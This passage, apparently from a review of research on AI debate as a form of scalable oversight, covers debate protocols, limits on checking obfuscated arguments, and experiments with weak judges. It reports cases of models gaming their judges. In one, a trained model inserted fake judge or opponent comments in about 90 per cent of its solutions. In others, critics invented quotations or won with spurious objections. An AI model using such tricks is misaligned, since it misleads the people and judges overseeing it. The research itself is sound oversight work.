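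The result shows that a human judge has little to do once the critic has found the faulty operation. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find that operation. In an obfuscated argument, no one can tell the judge which 13 bits to read.

### Making the defender find the error

In the protocols described so far, the critic has to say where the argument goes wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give this task to the defender instead. They call the defender Alice and the critic Bob. Leaving out some details, a debate goes like this:

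1. Alice makes a claim and divides it into sub-claims.
2. Bob states how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the sub-claim she picked, until they reach a question that a person can answer directly.
5. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and loses if she was wrong. The amount depends on how large the error was.

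Bob also has to be consistent across rounds. If he calls a claim unlikely and then accepts everything that supports it, Alice can collect a reward for pointing this out.

The false claim with 1,000 steps shows why this helps. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw is. Bob says that exactly one step is false, so he gives each step a 0.999 probability of being true. Alice picks a step and says that its probability is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is true, which happens in 999 cases out of 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has rejected her claim without finding the error, and she can't show that his probabilities are wrong.

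In a software company, Alice might be a system that writes code and Bob one that reviews it. A reviewer can often tell that a program probably has a bug without being able to find it. In this protocol, Bob can report that suspicion, and Alice must then supply enough tests to make it unreasonable.

But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a true claim. If all 1,000 steps are true and he says one of them is false, Alice gains only 0.001 by objecting, whichever step she picks. That may be far less than Bob gains by denying her claim. The protocol therefore protects only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot make much difference to the main claim.

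A majority among many pieces of evidence can be stable. Suppose Alice correctly says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that the claim is true if most of them do. To deny the claim, Bob has to say that at least 17 of the 66 do not support it. He doesn't have to say which ones, but the probabilities he gives that each of the 66 supports the claim will be too low by an average of at least 17/66, or about 0.26. Alice can pick a paper where his error is at least that large and gain accordingly.

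Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can do well against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims correctly. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can beat her on average with a limited amount of extra computing power, whether or not her argument is stable. An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject true claims of this kind because they had no way to tell them from false ones.

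The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Bob's best strategy also depends on hers, so he has to keep adapting to her during training. The proof's limit on his extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. For ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, so the limit is useful only if Alice divides each claim into very few sub-claims.

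The first version of the proof also contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and became co-authors of a version dated July 2026. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) had announced the protocol on an online forum. Beth Barnes commented there that the technical work impressed her, but that she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

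### Checking at random and rejecting fragile arguments

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen proposed a simpler protocol in 2026. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims, but now she states which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case she loses immediately, or pick a sub-claim at random for them to continue with. Alice wins if they reach a question that a person can answer and her answer matches the person's.

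Li and colleagues illustrate this with published papers too. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but most of the 99 do not. At most 49 of her 66 can then support it, so at least 17 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, slightly better than 1/4, of picking one that doesn't support the claim. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 support her claim, a single paper that doesn't is enough to take away her majority, and Bob's chance of picking it may be only 1/50.

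Now suppose that each paper's soundness depends in the same way on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more. Bob has to pick a false sub-claim three times in a row, so his chances multiply:

| | Alice says 66 of 99 | Alice says 50 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| False sub-claims if her claim is false | at least 17 | perhaps only 1 |
| Bob's chance of picking one | at least 1/4 | perhaps only 1/50 |
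| His chance over three levels | at least 1/64 | perhaps only 1/125,000 |
| Runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching her | about 190 | about 374,000 |

Checking every piece of evidence at the bottom would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. In the first column, Bob needs only a tiny fraction of that. If Alice's claim started with an even chance of being true and survives 190 runs, its probability rises to at least 95 per cent. In the second column, surviving 190 runs might barely change its probability.

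The same reasoning applies to other ways of combining sub-claims. For each one, Bob can calculate how to spread his random checks to get the best guaranteed chance of picking an error that matters. If that chance is 1 in ρ, the argument's sensitivity is ρ. The sensitivity is about 4 for the 66 papers, 50 for the 50 papers, and 1,000 for a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true. Li and colleagues show that limiting ρ is equivalent to requiring stability in the earlier protocol, so both protocols cover the same problems. But the new guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's strategy.

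Bob also needs to know much less than the critic in the original theory of debate, who had to see which part of an argument was false. Bob only has to understand how the parts fit together and then choose among them at random.

Bob can win by showing that an argument is fragile, even if he has found nothing wrong with it. One reason for this rule is that without it, Alice could win with arguments that are impractical to check. Another is that people make mistakes when they judge evidence. Suppose Alice has 50 papers and needs all of them. If people misjudge one paper in a hundred, independently, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of hers does not support her claim. If she has 66 papers and still needs only 50, she can be wrong about 16.

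But when Bob wins this way, he refutes only Alice's argument, not its conclusion. Fifty papers out of 99 are still a majority, so if she has counted correctly, her claim is true. Before taking her defeat as evidence that the claim is false, a judge would have to know whether true claims of that kind usually have a stronger argument. Alice needs only one such argument, and training gives her a reason to look for it.

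### The limit on checking

Li and colleagues prove that even a cleverer protocol could not also handle fragile arguments, as long as human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can question it but cannot see how it produces its answers.

The proof treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who can ask m questions. Suppose everything Alice says is true and her argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ. However the checker chooses the questions, there is a set of bottom-level answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were different, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of looking at any of them. A checker who looks at none of them can't tell the true claim from the false one and must give both the same verdict.

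To be right at least 90 per cent of the time in both cases, the checker must therefore ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. That is 800 for the argument with 1,000 steps and 100,000 for three levels of 50 papers out of 99. Dividing the argument differently does not reduce this number. If Alice splits a chain of 1,024 steps in half ten times, each level has a sensitivity of 2, but ρᵈ is still 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

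This is consistent with the finding that a judge may need to read only 13 bits, because the limit applies to Bob and the judge together. Bob can do most of the work by predicting what people would say, but an argument is obfuscated exactly when he can't do that work.

The limit leaves no efficient way to establish a true claim if every known argument for it is fragile. Ordinary mathematical proofs are fragile because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring these proofs to be written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check them in full, and using debate only for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. Neither method would cover arguments that need human judgement at every step and fail if any step is wrong. One example might be a plan for a rescue at sea that works only if two hundred separate judgements about weather, equipment and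 people are all correct.

Robust arguments may not need an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate depends on having two equally able systems, one of them honest. They design protocols in which one system defends a calculation and the judge makes spot checks. If changing up to 1 per cent of the human answers would not change the result, the number of answers the judge has to check is roughly proportional to 100 (the inverse of 1 per cent), however many the calculation uses. These protocols do not simply replace debate, because they need a complete description of the calculation at the start, whereas in debate Alice can work out her sub-claims as she goes. But the results suggest that when an argument is robust, much of the protection comes from random checks, which a judge could make without a critic.

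Chen and colleagues also show one way around the limit. If the system consults a database instead of a person, and the database is available in a suitable algebraic form, the judge needs only a single query to verify a calculation that uses it, even if the calculation is fragile. The algebra links the entries, so a false answer about one would disturb many others. Nobody knows how to put human judgement into such a form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could, since that would more or less require reading the code that people's judgement runs on. They suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they do not know how to design one.

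## Experiments with weaker judges

The proofs about debate assume that the judge gets the last step right, but people and models often get such steps wrong. To measure how often, researchers hold debates on questions whose answers they already know. A judge can approve a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

In most of these experiments, the researchers keep the debaters and the judge fixed and count how many verdicts are right. Only a few experiments use the verdicts to train the debaters and then test whether the debaters' answers improve.

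### Judges who have not read the story

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In the design described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. Each debater defends one of two answers to a question about the story and can show the judge quotations that are guaranteed to be genuine. In the consultancy version, one consultant defends an assigned answer, which has an even chance of being wrong. A judge who guesses will be right half the time in either version.

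Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate in 2022 with people in every role. According to Kenton and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between skilled people and 74 per cent after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who heard no arguments, and weaker model judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent.

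Khan and colleagues found that most wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, judges usually went wrong because they failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant.

These experiments favor honest debaters, because one genuine quotation may settle the question for a judge who hasn't read the story. Judges who can read the text gain less from a debate. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from finding evidence, and little from checking arguments.

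Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debates on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. The judge did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. The researchers then studied 24 debates in which their best judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had reasoned badly. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge had not used it. The other 12 came from a set of general questions. Six of these were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading.

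### Judges who can see the whole answer

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who already has all the information. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A computer can check both kinds of answer. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

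Simple accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything. If 70 answers out of 100 are right, that judge is 70 per cent accurate and never catches an error. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called macro-F1. It starts with a score for recognising right answers:

F1 = 2 × right answers approved / (2 × right answers approved + wrong answers approved + right answers rejected)

A second score measures how well the judge recognises wrong answers in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who approves everything gets 140/170, or 0.82, for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.41, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

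Three of the five pairs of models did much better with a critic:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 |

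The gains in the first three rows are 0.14 to 0.16. The gain for the larger Qwen pair falls to about 0.07 when the judge gets simpler instructions, because the judge does better in the consultancy with them.

Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. As a share of all verdicts, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in these three pairs, while false negatives hardly changed. With the Gemini models, 45 of the 120 proposed answers were wrong. The judge approved 22 of them after a consultancy and 10 after a debate. It rejected one right answer after a consultancy and none after a debate.

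From the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report, we can also work out how far to trust each kind of verdict after a debate:

| Judge | Proposed answers that were right | Approved answers that were right | Rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 89% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 83% | 85% |
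| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 79% | 73% |

On the logic puzzles, rejected answers were almost always wrong, but so were between one in nine and one in four of the approved answers. On the programming problems, approvals and rejections were about equally reliable. Approval always made an answer more likely to be right, but never by enough to establish that it was right.

The Claude pair departs from the pattern when we compare debate with showing the judge only the answer. Claude Opus 4.5, as judge, rejected about a third of the correct answers when it saw no arguments. Reading the critic's opening statement mainly made it accept more correct answers. It then rejected almost none of them, and it approved slightly more wrong answers than before.

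### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the three successful pairs from the other two. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer. And the judge had to check what the critic said instead of just summarising it.

One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram with n points, in which certain sizes added up to a given total s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program ruled out only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples supplied with the problem, found that the program handled them correctly and approved it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a small test case that neither debater had used, saw the program fail and rejected it.

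The smaller gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. A program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed on this input but misreported its output. The judge replied with a table of results in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99 per cent confidence.

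To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had another model review the judges' reasoning when the verdict was right. The judges in the three successful pairs did some checking of their own in 78 to 100 per cent of these cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions also failed together in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment does not show whether either would be enough alone.

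A judge can also do well by trusting a good critic. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for everyone, which accounts for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, a judge's approval is about as reliable as the critic's agreement, and a deceptive critic could mislead the judge.

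Further argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who read the rebuttals gave the same verdict as judges who did not in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Adding a second consultant didn't help either, so the benefit did not come merely from having more text to read.

The critic helped a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score after consultancies rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score after debates barely moved. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3. A large gap between critic and judge leaves more room for improvement, but the weakest judges in the study were also the ones that did not check, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use debate with a very weak judge.

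Debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. The update adds mathematics problems, on which debate beat consultancy by 15 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6 for the gpt-oss pair. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, scoring 0.750 against 0.746 after a debate. Hearing the proposer defend its answer had lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only restored it.

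Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 experiments, raised two objections in the comments. He worried that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject in balanced numbers, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that raw accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairs, so the gains are not an artefact of the score. Michael also argued that a critic who may agree is really a way to grade answers, and that safety research needs to test debaters who are trying to win. This second objection stands, because the experiments show that an independent second opinion can help a weaker judge but give little evidence of how the judge would cope with a determined opponent.

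### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested debaters who had to defend assigned answers, before judges with beliefs of their own. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, one true and one false. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each. The study collected 507 human judgements:

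| What the human judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, which is worse than having no effect.

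An accuracy of 57.6 per cent, though, is very weak evidence that the statement a judge picks is true. With two statements to choose from, guessing would be right half the time. The percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. Judges had started below 50 per cent, so the debates clearly moved them away from their errors, but this result alone doesn't show that they ended up better than chance. Even if we take the figure at face value, the statement a judge picks is false more than two times in five. A majority vote would need about 115 such judges, making their mistakes independently, to be right 95 per cent of the time.

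More confident judges are somewhat more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates, including some who went on to discuss them, and found that 61 per cent were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 per cent were right, but this group made only about a quarter of the judgements.

Model judges gained less. Most already had the facts. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In most settings debate made no significant difference.

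The researchers also told some model judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Debate tended to entrench Claude Sonnet 4 in whatever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 4 to 20 per cent when it started from a false belief. It is hard to know how much these changes reflect persuasion, because the researchers told the judges both to speak from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were good enough.

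Rahman and colleagues ran a similar study in 2025 with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about contested claims. By Carro and colleagues' account, debate also beat consultancy in that study, but the human judges gained less. Model judges with assigned personalities did better than both the people and the ordinary model judges, but Carro and colleagues did not find this in their own study. A model judge's response to debate seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the experimenters give it a belief.

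### Juries and shared mistakes

An extra judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly went wrong on the same questions.

Discussion can make shared mistakes worse. Carro and colleagues put model judges with opposite assigned beliefs on panels of three or seven and let them discuss the debate they had read. Judges in the minority often gave way to the majority. On panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for those with the wrong answer, even though the judges who were right had been more confident.

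Carro and colleagues suggest, on thin evidence, that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones under such conditions, which would count against the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Judges who were right changed their minds more often than judges who were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for confidence, and it reversed on panels made up of different models. The experiment also did not test AI debate, since the panel members discussed a case among themselves with no stronger model to expose their errors. It does suggest that a panel of identical judges should vote without talking first, because accuracy dropped from 49 to 44 per cent when panels of three had to reach a consensus.

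Debaters can exploit mistakes that judges share. If every judge overrates confident language, a debater can learn to use it in every debate, whereas no debater can plan around a judge who misreads one argument in twenty at random. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a remedy. Carro and colleagues' results support part of the proposal, since discussion improved mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent. But their debaters were not searching for the judges' weaknesses, and their results are averages over ordinary claims, so they can't show how a jury performs on the claims most likely to fool it, which is what Voudouris and colleagues want to know.

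### Training by debate

In training, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, so a model has many chances to discover what that judge will fall for. Exploiting such weaknesses is called reward hacking. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates, but not as models learned to win consultancies.

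In 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge and comparing three sources of reward. In the first, the judge read the solution alone. In the second, it also read a criticism by another copy of the model being trained. The third replaced the judge with a program that knew the correct answers. The best accuracy on new problems was:

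| Source of reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between the first row and the third. That gain of two points is small, and the critic's effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, accuracy soon began to fall while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is valuable because developers who don't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

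However, the critics were not honest. Kenton and colleagues told some of them to confirm correct solutions and others to attack every solution as strongly as they could, but both groups came to behave alike because training rewarded only rejections. They often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but they also raised trivial objections to the wording of problems and, late in training, rarely accepted a solution as correct.

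When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly, without reasoning first, the critics began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply then kept the judge more accurate and improved the model's answers. Elasky and colleagues had found rebuttals useless, but their critics weren't rewarded for lying, and a reply probably helps more when there are false accusations to answer.

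A model can also improve while its judge gets worse. In another 2026 training experiment, by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's answers to mathematics problems became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Suppose 70 answers out of 100 are right, and the judge approves 30 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. A right answer is three times as likely to earn a reward, so training favours it. Yet 49 of the 76 answers the judge rejects are right. Training on such verdicts can therefore improve the model even though a rejection is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

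Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on whether judges can learn to accept truths. They trained a critic using the known answers. It learned to tell quite well whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for the critic to learn from.

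Nobody has comparable results yet for the newer protocols that deal with obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the version in which the critic estimates probabilities. They found that the theory's assumptions did not hold, including that each side learns to play nearly as well as possible against the other.

All the successful training results come from problems with a definite answer. Even then, after a critic exposes a faulty step, the judge may have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong, because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer.
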